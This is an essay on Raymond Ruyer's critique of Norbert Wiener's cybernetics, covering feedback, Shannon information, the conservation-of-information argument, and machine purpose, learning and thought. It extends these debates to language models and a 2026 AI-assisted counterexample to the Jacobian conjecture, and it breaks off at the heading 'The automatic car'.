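# Raymond Ruyer's reading of Norbert Wiener's Cybernetics and The Human Use of Human Beings

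## Wiener's two books and how Ruyer came to them, 1948 to 1954

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He set it out in two books, *Cybernetics* (1948) and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The French philosopher Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) responded with *La Cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* (1954), an early book-length critique of the whole programme. Ruyer accepted much of what Wiener wrote about self-regulating machines and about messages. He denied that such machines learn, have purposes or think, and that information is the same as negative entropy, a physicist's measure of order. He also asked where information comes from, a question he thought Wiener could not answer.

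### The two books and their French readers

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the origins of *Cybernetics or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* in its introduction (second edition, 1961). The book grew out of more than a decade of work with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard, who shared his view that the best opportunities in science lay in the neglected areas between established fields. During the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow studied how to predict an aeroplane's position from the path it had already flown. Gunners needed this prediction because an aeroplane flies at a speed comparable to that of the shell fired at it, so they had to aim at where the aeroplane would be. Since the gunner and the pilot were both parts of the system, Wiener needed a mathematical description of them too.

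Wiener and Bigelow concluded that control engineering and communication engineering are one subject, because both deal with messages, whether a wire, a lever or a nerve carries them. Wiener defines a message as a sequence of measurable events spread out in time. This definition suits engineers well, but it leaves out what anyone means by the message.

*Cybernetics* is a difficult book, with pages of mathematics among the philosophy. Wiener called *The Human Use of Human Beings* its "small popular companion". He wrote it for general readers, and used it to warn about what automatic machinery might do to society.

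In the spring of 1947, as Triclot (2010) recounts in *La machine à gouverner*, Wiener came to France for a congress on harmonic analysis at Nancy, the university where Ruyer spent most of his career. This coincidence is not evidence that the two men met. In Paris, the publisher Enrique Freymann, of Hermann, persuaded Wiener to write the general account he had always refused to write, and he wrote it that summer in Mexico. MIT's press objected to the plan, and the two publishers agreed to release the book jointly in October 1948. The Paris printing of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) was in English, ran to 191 pages and appeared in a series of scientific monographs. The book was reprinted five times in six months.

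On 28 December 1948 the Dominican priest and logician Dominique Dubarle introduced cybernetics to readers of *Le Monde*, under a headline about a coming "machine à gouverner" (machine for governing). Triclot counts this among the first reactions anywhere in the general press. A cybernetics circle formed in Paris around 1950, with the physicist Louis de Broglie as its honorary president. Wiener lectured at the Collège de France in 1950 and 1951, and in January 1951 he attended a large Paris congress on calculating machines and human thought, as Sunseri (2023) notes in *"Ciberneretica" simondoniana*. *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in French as *Cybernétique et société* in 1952. Popular books by French authors followed, while the Communist press attacked cybernetics as an American mystification. By the time Ruyer published on the subject, a French reader could know a great deal about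 cybernetics without reading Wiener.

### Feedback

Both books centre on feedback, which a thermostat shows in its simplest form. Somebody sets the dial to 20 degrees. The thermometer reads 17, and the gap of three degrees closes a switch that starts the furnace. The room warms, and when the reading reaches 20, the switch opens and the furnace stops. Heat leaks out through the walls, the reading falls, and the cycle begins again. The furnace's effect on the room thus becomes an input that alters what the furnace does next. If somebody opens a window, the furnace runs longer, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Engineers use the term "servomechanism" for a machine like this one, which uses feedback to reduce the gap between its present state and a set target.

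Such a machine can also overshoot its target. Radiators stay hot for a while after the furnace stops, so the room gets too warm. With a long delay and a strong response, each correction may overshoot further than the last. Wiener describes this failure, which engineers call "hunting", in a ship's steering engine, where the rudder can swing more and more wildly until the mechanism breaks down.

Wiener thought that the same circuit was at work in the body. A man picking up a pencil wills only to pick it up, not to contract each muscle, and most people could not name the muscles. His nerves signal, moment by moment, how far he still is from picking it up, and his movement reduces the difference. If that is right, there ought to be a bodily counterpart of hunting. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there is an illness in which a patient who reaches for a pencil overshoots and goes into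 uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there is. It is called purpose tremor, and it often goes with injury to the cerebellum.

This is respectable evidence, because the two men had predicted the symptom from how machinery behaves before they heard of the disease. But it is evidence only about how the hand reaches the pencil. In Wiener's own description, a person first decides to pick up the pencil, and the circuit then carries out the decision, much as a thermostat holds a room at the 20 degrees someone has set. Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow were nonetheless willing to call behaviour controlled by feedback purposeful, and Ruyer was not.

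### The quantity of information, and entropy

Wiener and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, both published in 1948 a way of measuring how much information a message carries. The measure depends on how probable each message was among all those that the sender might have chosen. In Shannon's form it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit, which corresponds to one choice between two equally likely options.

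If four messages are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/4. The base-2 logarithm of 1/4 is −2, so each message contributes 1/4 × 2, or half a bit, to the sum, for a total of 2 bits. That is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which message somebody sent: one to find the right pair, and another to find the message within it. If the probabilities are unequal, say 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the total drops to 1.75 bits, because the receiver can guess better. If one message is certain, the total is zero.

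The formula does not depend on what the messages mean. H is 2 bits whether the four messages are birthday greetings or orders to open fire. A random string of letters scores higher than a French passage of the same length, because French spelling is partly predictable. This is the right measure for designing a telephone line, but Ruyer used the word "information" in another sense from the start, as Philippe Gagnon (2013) observes in *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?*. For Ruyer, the apparatus of communication serves no purpose unless it puts one conscious being in touch with another. Gagnon, who has written on Ruyer for years and with sympathy, adds that Ruyer approached the problem more as a psychologist than as a physicist, and probably lacked the competence to defend the physical sense of the term.

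That physical sense leads to entropy, a concept from the study of heat. The visible state of a gas, such as its temperature and pressure, fits an enormous number of different arrangements of its molecules, and entropy measures how many. Ten coins on a tray work in a similar way. Only one arrangement shows ten heads, whereas 252 show five heads and five tails. If the coins all start as heads and someone shakes the tray, they will almost certainly move towards an even mixture, because there are so many more ways of being mixed. This is why entropy is often described as disorder. Its formula has the same form as Shannon's, but Wiener went further and treated information as entropy with the sign reversed, which Ruyer objected to.

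### Ruyer before cybernetics

Ruyer came from Plainfaing in the Vosges and studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris before he settled at Nancy. Vaillant, in *Raymond Ruyer, l'impatience métaphysique*, describes him as a conservative and anti-Marxist who was hostile to existentialism and remote from the main philosophical currents of his day, although Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Gilles Deleuze both read him attentively. He began as a mechanist, and his 1930 thesis sketched a renovated mechanism that was meant to cover matter, life and mind. Within a few years he had reversed his position and held that the material structure an observer describes from outside is the outward appearance of something that has a subjective side of its own.

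Ruyer took his best cases from biology. As a prisoner of war he shared a camp with the embryologist Étienne Wolff, and experiments on embryos, which can regulate their own development, stayed at the centre of his thinking. A simple chemical may set off the formation of an organ. Because the organ contains far more than the chemical does, Ruyer counted the discovery of such a chemical as a failure for mechanism, though many biologists would count it as a success. In *Néo-finalisme* (1952) he concluded more generally that living beings are guided by aims that no arrangement of parts explains.

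Ruyer did allow for things with no inner life. In his view, a mountain is a mere aggregate, and a bicycle or a radar set gets its organization from the person who built it. So he had a settled view of machines before he wrote about Wiener's. Blanchard (2016), in *Ruyer et le transhumanisme*, also says that Ruyer had already formed his conception of purpose when he encountered information theory in the 1950s.

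Gagnon suggests that Ruyer, a philosopher of embryos, took up telephones and calculating machines because he thought that studying information, rather than life in general, was the quicker way to reach what cybernetics cannot explain. The choice makes sense because embryos are poorly understood, and someone can always reply that biologists will soon find the missing mechanism. A telephone's designers know what every part does, so if something in a conversation does not come from the telephone, that should be easier to see.

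### The text and its editions

The first result was a 1952 article, "Le problème de l'information et la cybernétique", in the *Journal de psychologie normale et pathologique*. Gagnon (2016) cites the article in *Ruyer, la pensée de l'espace et la métaphore fondatrice de la connaissance*. Flammarion published the 237-page book in Paris two years later.

Ruyer later revised the book, cutting some passages and adding a closing chapter on the problems of cybernetics in 1967, which includes a dialogue. Sources disagree on the date of this second edition: Vaillant gives 1967, a library record of *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* gives 1968, and Gagnon has used both. Ruyer probably finished the new chapter in 1967 and the book carried the later date.

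*Cybernetics and the Origin of Information* (2024), the first English translation, is by Amélie Berger-Soraruff, Andrew Iliadis, Daniel W. Smith and Ashley Woodward. They translate the second edition and restore the passages Ruyer had cut from it, marking them with bold square brackets. In a review of the translation, *Ruyer and his Elements towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, Gagnon (2024) finds this decision debatable, because Ruyer probably dropped some passages after coming to think them misguided. Gagnon's example is a remark that the information content of the early universe's organization had no significance for its later organization. This seems to imply that the world cannot keep its order unless a human being imparts it, which is hard to reconcile with Ruyer's view that consciousness is found throughout nature. The bracketed passages are therefore good evidence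 of what Ruyer thought in 1954, but not of what he thought in 1967.

Ruyer probably read *Cybernetics* in Hermann's printing, the obvious copy for a professor in France. For *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he could have used either the American edition of 1950 or the French translation of 1952. When he wrote the first edition of his own book, published in 1954, he cannot have known the two chapters that Wiener added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, one on machines that learn and reproduce themselves and one on brain waves. His criticism should therefore be judged against what Wiener had written in 1948 and 1950.

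### How closely did he read Wiener?

In a 2021 article in *Philosophie*, Alix Veilhan proposed that Ruyer was more occupied with developing his own project than with engaging in dialogue with Wiener, Shannon and the other early theorists. Gagnon, who reports this thesis in his review, grants that Ruyer was capable of this. In *La gnose de Princeton* (1974), Ruyer presented his own ideas as those of a group of American astrophysicists, a ruse to win the readers that Parisian intellectuals had denied him. But Gagnon doubts that the same suspicion applies to the book on cybernetics, and he thinks the translators' endnotes could help establish real points of convergence between Ruyer's arguments and open questions about information.

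Some evidence supports Veilhan. In a summary of his own philosophy, Ruyer wrote that the analysis of automata and the criticism of information theory might offer "the most lasting hope of reaching something like a new theology", which was hardly Wiener's concern. Stronger evidence comes from the 1954 book, where, Sunseri reports, Ruyer called cybernetics too deterministic because it drew on physics but neglected microphysics and thermodynamics, which might have opened the way to a partial indeterminism. Yet Wiener's first chapter, "Newtonian and Bergsonian Time", contrasts reversible mechanics with the one-way time of statistical physics, and his second has "Statistical Mechanics" in its title. Perhaps Ruyer had the machines in mind rather than the book. If not, he had read those chapters lightly.

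Ruyer's main argument, however, starts from a point Wiener had conceded. The essay *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* traces it to Wiener's admission that no operation on a message can increase the information it carries. Ruyer must have noticed this concession to build on it. Veilhan may well be right that theology motivated Ruyer, but Ruyer could still have found a real gap in Wiener's theory. Any particular doctrine that Ruyer attributes to Wiener still needs checking against Wiener's own text.

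## What Ruyer accepted from Wiener, and his argument that machines cannot originate information

### What Ruyer granted

Ruyer agreed with the cyberneticians that some machines really do regulate themselves. A thermostat, for example, needs no supervision once someone has built it and set the dial. He also accepted that an automatic device can outperform a person at routine steering. His example, as Gagnon reports it, is a machine that is far better than any human at avoiding a post in its path.

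Ruyer also accepted that an information machine (his term for a machine that transmits, stores or transforms messages) need not damage the messages it handles, whereas a steam engine always wastes some of its heat. For example, a sender can repeat every digit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If noise turns this into 101, a receiver that takes a majority vote still recovers the 1. With better codes of this kind, engineers can copy and amplify a message across an ocean with very few errors. Gagnon, developing Ruyer's position, writes that no machine can restore degraded information. This is too strong if "degraded" means damaged. If it means lost altogether, so that nothing in the signal or anywhere else points to the original, no person can restore it either.

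Ruyer also welcomed automation, in passages that appear in English in Matthew Segall's essay *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*. He wrote that the brain is too weak to bear the mass of information that printing has accumulated in libraries, and that the new machines could free it "just as high-powered machines have begun to liberate human muscles". He hoped they would take over everything "slavish" in surveillance and control. (The French engineering word for servo control is *asservissement*, literally enslavement, so he may have intended a pun.) Wiener was gloomier, warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that automatic factories could bring worse unemployment than in the 1930s.

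Ruyer therefore distinguished two kinds of cybernetics. "Effective" cybernetics is "pure technics stripped of its pretensions", an aid to living beings with their own purposes. "Ambitious" cybernetics inflates the same techniques into a theory of what life and mind are. Wiener's device for predicting an aeroplane's path is effective cybernetics, and the claim that the gunner is just another such device is ambitious cybernetics.

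Some of Wiener's best work was physiology, rather than metaphysics or the building of machines. One example is his prediction of purpose tremor from the hunting of steering engines. Ruyer could probably accept such work, since, as Gagnon explains, he did not object to physiologists looking for pure mechanisms in organisms and finding them. In a 1952 article in *Les temps modernes*, he even recommended mechanical models of consciousness to philosophers, arguing that the models' limitations could lead to more precise definitions.

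### The argument

Ruyer's main argument sets one part of ambitious cybernetics against another. It runs as follows.

1. No operation on a message can, on average, increase the information it carries.
2. An information machine only operates on the messages fed into it, so its output never holds more information than its input.
3. A brain is an information machine.
4. So no brain adds information to what it receives, and everyone who sends a message is only passing something on.
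5. But there are messages, and the information in them must have come from somewhere.

The first step comes almost word for word from Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Ruyer called the second "the principle of the conservation of information". The third is the most ambitious. In the *Cybernetics* chapter "Computing Machines and the Nervous System", Wiener compares nerve cells to the relays of a computer. If all three steps are right, anyone who traces a message back from its receiver to its sender, and then to whoever taught the sender, will find only relays and never a source. Ruyer accepted the claim about messages but rejected the one about brains.

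Ruyer compared a machine that creates information to a perpetual-motion machine. A computer, as Segall quotes him, "can no more freely create information than a simple machine can freely create work". He argued that a telephone receiver will not start talking on its own, any more than a wheel will start turning because it is fixed to an axle. Putting static on the line and waiting for it to become speech would be like trying to cross the sea without fuel by hoping that water molecules will keep hitting the stern harder than the bow. A ship needs coal or oil, and an information machine "needs human beings to feed it". Ruyer could not see how anyone would ever send a message if human beings were telephones too.

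These comparisons draw on two different laws of physics. A wheel that set itself going would violate the conservation of energy by creating energy out of nothing. The ship would use energy already in the sea, but it would break the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out getting steady work from the random motion of molecules at a single temperature. Wiener described his own statement about messages as an application of the second law, so the ship is the better comparison. Unlike energy, information can disappear, so "conservation" is a slightly misleading name for a principle that sets an upper limit and allows any amount of loss.

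### Testing the first step

Information theorists have a general proof of Wiener's statement, which they call the data-processing inequality. Let X be the original message, Y what a machine receives and Z what it puts out, and suppose that Z depends on X only through Y. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

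By Shannon's formula, a choice among four equally likely messages, A, B, C and D, carries 2 bits. If a machine prints A and B correctly but prints C for both C and D, its output is A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time and C half the time. Each of these three outputs contributes half a bit, for a total of 1.5 bits. No later machine can recover the missing half-bit from the printout alone, because nothing in it distinguishes the Cs that were originally Ds. If the machine had only renamed the four messages, all 2 bits would have survived, but no processing could have yielded more than 2 bits about the original.

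The first step is therefore sound. The trouble is that it covers less than Ruyer needed, and Wiener's own paragraph shows why. Immediately after the sentence Ruyer relied on, Wiener adds that specifying an ambiguous situation more fully will generally gain information. Somebody who reads a thermometer is not operating on a message. She is finding something out, and Wiener gives a formula for how much. If a quantity varies about its average with mean square a, and the instrument's error has mean square b, then (for bell-shaped distributions) one reading is worth

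½ log₂ ((a + b)/b)

bits. With a three times as large as b, the fraction is 4 and the reading is worth exactly one bit. Nobody sent that bit. A thermostat gets it just as a person does.

Wiener's general model for this was Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts fast molecules of a gas from slow ones. The demon can act only on information it gets by interacting with the molecules. Wiener suggested that enzymes, and perhaps human beings, are demons of this kind for as long as they last. This suggestion gives him an answer to the fifth step, that information comes in from the surroundings. Ruyer's chain of relays has no beginning only because it leaves out what people learn without being told.

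Chance is another source of information. Suppose a machine receives one of the four messages, tosses a coin, and prints the result beside the message. The output now carries 3 bits where the input carried 2. This contradicts the claim that the output never contains more information than the input, though it does not violate the data-processing inequality, since only 2 of the 3 bits are about the original message. Ruyer would reply that coin tosses are static, and he was right that static does not turn into speech by itself. But a machine can also produce random variants and discard those that fail a test, as natural selection does with organisms, and the telephone example does not cover that. Segall answers that selection can only sort among creatures that already strive for something. That may be true, but it is a claim about value and does not depend on the conservation of information.

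The data-processing inequality holds whatever does the processing, so a conscious reader who has only the printout cannot tell C from D either. If Ruyer denies that a brain is a machine, he has therefore not yet explained how it could create information. The brain would need some other input.

Ruyer wrote that the "I" of a human speaker "is not an absolute origin", though it is not a mere relay either. In his view, someone who composes even a modest message is guided by a theme, which is a meaning grasped as a whole before the words exist. The speaker therefore brings into space something "that cannot simply be taken from another part of space". Wiener held that human beings receive information through the senses. Ruyer thought they also receive it from outside space, and the mathematics cannot show which of them is right.

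### Quantity or meaning?

In the first step, "information" means the statistical quantity, which is higher for static than for conversation. In the fifth step, the information that needs a source is a message that means something to somebody. The data-processing inequality does not deal with meaning. If Ruyer meant the quantity throughout, machines with sensors or coin tosses do originate information, or at least obtain it without a human sender. He could not borrow his first step from Wiener if he meant meaning throughout.

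Cyberneticians had blurred the two senses of information before Ruyer did. Gagnon notes that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel faulted Wiener for sometimes bringing information too close to meaning. Segall puts much of the blame on behaviourism. Once psychologists identified the meaning of a message with the behaviour it sets off, a machine that reacts to a signal could count as understanding it. On this reading, Ruyer was showing Wiener that if meaning is only the quantity of information and people are only relays, nobody can begin a conversation. He was not trying to prove anything about meaning from a theorem about quantity. His objection is a good one against anyone who holds both views, but it does not establish that meaning obeys a conservation law, and Ruyer had no measure of meaning with which to state one.

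Ruyer (1966) later separated the two senses himself. In *La lecture et ses implications*, a short paper on reading, he says that information in the physical sense is the inverse of disorder but that psychological information is not always so. One of his examples is an intelligence test that scrambles the letters in the names of car makers. ROFD is disordered, yet a reader sees FORD in it at once. A postman likewise reads "Meurte-et-Moselle" without hesitating, although the name of the département has lost an h. According to Ruyer, a reading machine rejects outright any word that does not match one in its store. Ordinary spelling correctors have since proved him wrong. The human reader's feat is also less mysterious than he made it look, because she already knows the names of some cars, and that knowledge is a second input.

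### Bonsack's objection

In the 1954 edition, Ruyer traced information back to a consciousness like ours. François Bonsack, a Swiss philosopher, objected to this in a 1961 book and again at a symposium on the concept of information at Royaumont Abbey, north of Paris. *Book Symposium on Le concept d'information dans la science contemporaine* (Iliadis, Mellamphy et al., 2015) dates the meeting to 1962 and lists Wiener among the speakers. The proceedings came out in 1965. According to Gagnon, Bonsack rejected the idea that only human beings originate information. His objection is appealing because tree rings recorded the ages of trees before anyone existed to count them.

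Georges Chapouthier, whom Gagnon cites, finds a dualism in Ruyer's restriction but thinks it kept Ruyer from the common error of attributing the properties of a language to genetic information.

Gagnon partly agrees with Bonsack, because the passage about the early universe, later cut, seems to make the world's order depend on human beings. Bonsack was attacking the 1954 text, and the revised edition dropped several passages that exaggerated the gap between mind and world. The later Ruyer can say that information originates wherever there is consciousness, including in an amoeba or an embryo.

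But this answer weakens the telephone example, which was persuasive because everybody agrees that there are people at both ends of the line and none in the wire. If consciousness extends down to molecules, somebody has to explain why a computer, which is made of molecules, has none of its own. Ruyer could return to his older view that a machine is a mere aggregate, but information theory does not support that view.

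### Language models and the Jacobian conjecture

Segall applies Ruyer's argument to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of one. He calls such a model a magnificent relay. He grants that it can produce combinations not found in its training text, but argues that "novelty of pattern is not origination of meaning". He says the meaning came from the people who wrote that text.

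As evidence, he cites model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when each is trained on the output of the one before. We would expect this from the data-processing inequality, since the later models have access to the original text only through the earlier ones. However, a sentence whispered along a row of children deteriorates too, and this doesn't show that children cannot originate information. A model that can run experiments or consult a proof checker has a source of information besides the output of earlier models.

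The Jacobian conjecture is a harder case for Segall. It dates from a 1939 paper and concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo it.

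In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found using the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*. He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

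The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. For the determinant to be constant, well over a thousand coefficients have to vanish together, far more than the map has coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians explained the example geometrically only afterwards, starting from the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one. The three points arise because a cubic with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, depending on which factor is taken as the linear polynomial.

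The counterexample would give zero bits of information, in Shannon's sense, to an ideal reasoner who knew all the consequences of the axioms of mathematics. The axioms already implied it, so for that reasoner the probability that the conjecture was false had always been 1. Algorithmic information theory, which Gagnon suggests may suit Ruyer's ideas better than Shannon's theory, gives a similar result. It measures an object's information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program could list every polynomial map with rational coefficients, test each against more and more pairs of points, and stop at the first counterexample, although it might run for longer than the universe has existed. The counterexample it found would contain hardly more information than the program. But human proofs also add little or no information on either measure, so if this is why Fable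 originated nothing, the same reasoning applies to Euclid.

Real mathematicians do not know all the consequences of their axioms. A mathematician who had given the conjecture a 90 per cent chance of being true would have gained −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, of information on learning that it was false. Nobody had put that answer into the machine, because nobody knew it. Fable started from a human question and a great deal of human mathematics, as every mathematician does.

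Ruyer wrote that a machine's poem acquires meaning when somebody reads it, so the reader is its real author. This may be true of poems, but it doesn't fit the counterexample, because the three points land on the same spot whoever is reading, and even someone who badly wanted the conjecture to be true could not read the map as supporting it. A better comparison is an intelligence test that Ruyer discusses in the same paper, in which one square in a grid of drawings is blank. Only one drawing belongs there, and he thinks a person who supplies it has grasped something objective. Segall could still argue that Fable filled the square without grasping anything and that the understanding came later, from people like Tao, though Tao says he talked the problem over with a chatbot.

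Ruyer's own account of invention makes it harder to defend excluding machines. He called invention "un rétablissement d'information", a restoration of information, and compared it to solving a crossword whose solution already exists in the setter's mind. Gagnon explains that Ruyer thought absolute novelty was an illusion, and that a free agent faces a range of possibilities and has to find one that will hold. Yet Gagnon denies that automata invent, because they only select among possibilities already given. By that standard Ruyer's human inventor does not invent either. If finding what was already there counts as invention when a mathematician does it, the result gives no reason to deny that Fable invents too. Ruyer's defenders would have to deny it on the ground that Fable is not conscious, and the conservation of information cannot establish whether Fable is conscious.

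## Ruyer's case against machines that learn, have purposes or think

Ruyer's other arguments about machines do not depend on the conservation of information. They concern what it is to have a purpose, to learn and to think.

### Purpose

Wiener's account of purpose comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed studying any object by how it and its surroundings affect each other, and ignoring how it works inside. The idea grew out of the anti-aircraft predictor project, which, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, was not a success.

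"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. Most machines fail this test. A roulette wheel is designed to be aimless, a clock runs regularly but not towards a final state, and a gun can be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo passes because it steers by its remaining distance from the target.

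They reserve the philosophical word "teleology" for purpose controlled by this kind of feedback. Scientists had come to distrust teleology because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. The new definition avoids this problem, because the torpedo turns in response to its current error. The definition also covers animals. A cat that runs to where the mouse will be makes what they call a first-order prediction. A boy who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order one, because he must also foresee the stone's path.

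The definition is loose in places. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful without it, since the strike is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. More oddly, they base the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary action, which Wiener later illustrated with the example of picking up a pencil. Nobody gets that awareness by watching inputs and outputs. They took the idea of purpose from human experience and then applied it to a torpedo because of how the torpedo moves.

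Ruyer replied that the torpedo's goal belongs to the people who built and launched it. He called the mechanism's own activity "framed" (*encadrée*), and he called the conscious activity that sets it up, uses it and judges it "framing" (*encadrante*). Blanchard explains that a framed device can maintain a norm automatically, but it works from one part to the next and one instant to the next, and cannot stand back from its own operation to aim at the norm. Framing happens both before the machine runs, when somebody makes it, and afterward, when somebody is pleased or displeased with what it did.

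The thermostat set at 20 degrees uses feedback to close the gap between the reading and the dial, which is all that mechanical feedback does. A woman in the room finds 20 stuffy and turns it down to 18. In January she sees the bill and turns it down further. She is also correcting errors, but she judges the setting itself by comfort or thrift, and by that standard 20 was a mistake. The thermostat cannot detect that kind of mistake. Ruyer called her kind of feedback axiological, meaning that a value governs it. In a 1958 text that Gagnon summarises, he wrote of an ideal beyond the "ideals" of the regulators.

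An engineer could add a second device that lowers the dial whenever fuel prices rise. Ruyer would point out that somebody decided fuel prices should count. The same reply applies to any further device, and it ends with a conscious being who values something. But it isn't obvious that human beings pass the same test. The body keeps itself near 37 degrees and gets hungry when it lacks food, and no human being chose either arrangement. A Darwinian will say that natural selection installed them from outside the individual, much as an engineer installs a set point. If a torpedo's goal is not its own because it came from elsewhere, then a person's hunger is not their own either. Ruyer would answer that an organism frames its own mechanisms, but that is the point in dispute.

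Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, had a better answer. In *A Critique of Cybernetics*, published in 1953, a year before Ruyer's book, he too objected that the torpedo carries out a purpose without having one. Jonas argued that the difference is need. An animal has to keep taking in food to exist, so it matters to the cat whether she catches the mouse, whereas a torpedo exists just as well switched off. This argument holds no matter who or what installed the hunger, and it doesn't need themes from outside space. But it doesn't rule out purpose in a machine that has to keep itself going in the same way, and someone might one day build one.

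### Learning

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener counts a machine as learning when feedback changes its general pattern of performance as well as correcting particular movements. He thought the idea was as old as cybernetics. In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he points out that the anti-aircraft predictor used the last few moments of a flight to predict where the aeroplane would go next, and the records of many flights to determine how to make that prediction.

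Wiener gave a more exact definition in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and it learns if that rule changes so that its performance tends to improve by some criterion of merit. His main example is a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. For each legal move, a program like this adds up a figure of merit from factors such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, then plays the move with the highest figure.

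Wiener supposes that the three features, command, mobility and pieces, might have weights of 9, 4 and 4. Say one move gains two units of command, and another gains one of command, one of mobility and two of pieces. The first scores 18 and the second 21, so the machine plays the second. From time to time it stops playing and goes through its old games, counting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, to find which weights correlate best with winning. Suppose it arrives at 10, 3 and 2. The first move then scores 20 and the second 17, so the machine plays the first. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Samuel's program could beat Samuel fairly regularly. He was not an expert, and with more practice he regained the advantage.

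Wiener knew people would say that the programmer, Samuel, had put all this in. He agreed that in one sense Samuel had. But Samuel can't have foreseen every habit the program would pick up, or he would have had no trouble beating it.

For Ruyer, learning means setting up a new feedback circuit, which is more than running an existing one. Gagnon reports that Ruyer considered cybernetic feedback an impoverished version of real feedback, which follows a theme rather than a calculation of probabilities. For example, a girl who takes up the violin cannot at first hear that she is flat. Nobody can give her the error signal, because hearing the error is a large part of what she has to learn. She is guided by an idea of good playing that she could not define and that changes as she improves, whereas winning was already defined for Samuel's checkers program.

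Wiener concedes some of this. He says that a machine cannot learn a successful policy without an objective criterion of success, and gives the example of the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Much of what people learn is more like that croquet game than like checkers. But someone also tells a child what counts as winning at checkers, and we still say that she learns the game. Ruyer's definition of learning fits the violin only because it is so strict that it wrongly excludes checkers.

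Machines can also set up circuits. In the 1961 preface Wiener describes an apparatus with known components (a "white box") that turns itself into the working equivalent of an unknown device (a "black box"). The experimenter feeds the same random noise to both. For each component, the apparatus multiplies the component's output by the black box's output, averages the product over time, and uses that average to set how strongly to include the component. The finished circuit may be quite different inside from the black box, and no engineer had to know the circuit in advance. Ruyer could still say that an engineer arranged the process and that no theme guided the apparatus. But this objection is no longer about circuits, and it changes his case that machines don't learn into a case that they are not conscious.

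### Thinking

There is less of a definition of thinking to attack. The 1943 paper says that the same analysis applies to machines and living things, however complex their behaviour, and that no qualitative difference between them had been found so far. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the authors had decided not to look inside either. They do go on to list structural differences, such as the eye having 6.5 million cones while a television receiver scans one point at a time, but they treat these as matters of engineering.

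Ruyer granted that a diagram of a voluntary act looks much like a diagram of an automatic machine, but he thought anyone could find the difference by looking at a landscape. Someone standing at a fork sees all the possible paths together in one field of view, and so can choose a good one. In a machine, parts push on neighbouring parts until the whole settles into some balance, which determines the path. Ruyer called this seeing everything at once *survol*, a survey or flying-over. It does not need a little man inside the head who watches the picture. Ruyer writes in *Néo-finalisme* that consciousness "knows itself without observing itself" (quoted in *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*).

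Samuel's program also compares all its options before it moves, but not in a way that would satisfy Ruyer. It compares them one at a time. An engineer could build a circuit for each move and run them all at once, but that would not satisfy him either. He has a point, which William James made in 1890 with the example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. Even if they all think hard and at exactly the same time, none of them has thought of the whole sentence.

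But a brain looks like the twelve men, since its cells are in different places and each affects only the cells it connects with. According to Gagnon, Ruyer held that if everything in the nervous system obeyed classical physics, the unity of the visual field would be a "false existence". So he had to suppose that classical physics leaves out something about brains, which is a large assumption to make in order to explain how a man chooses a road. If brains instead somehow produce the unity out of separate parts, then the fact that a machine has separate parts doesn't show that it can't think.

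Perhaps the two sides are describing different things. Claparède-Petitpierre (2023), in *Le servo-mécanisme et l'amibe*, compares Ruyer with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who adopted Wiener's ideas and located the mind in loops that run through an organism and its surroundings. He concludes that Bateson's objective account and Ruyer's subjective one complete each other. This reading is sensible, and it would reduce much of the quarrel over the torpedo to a disagreement about the word "purpose". Ruyer would probably have rejected it, because he thought that themes change what happens in the world. If they do, there should be something that machines do badly.

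### The automatic car

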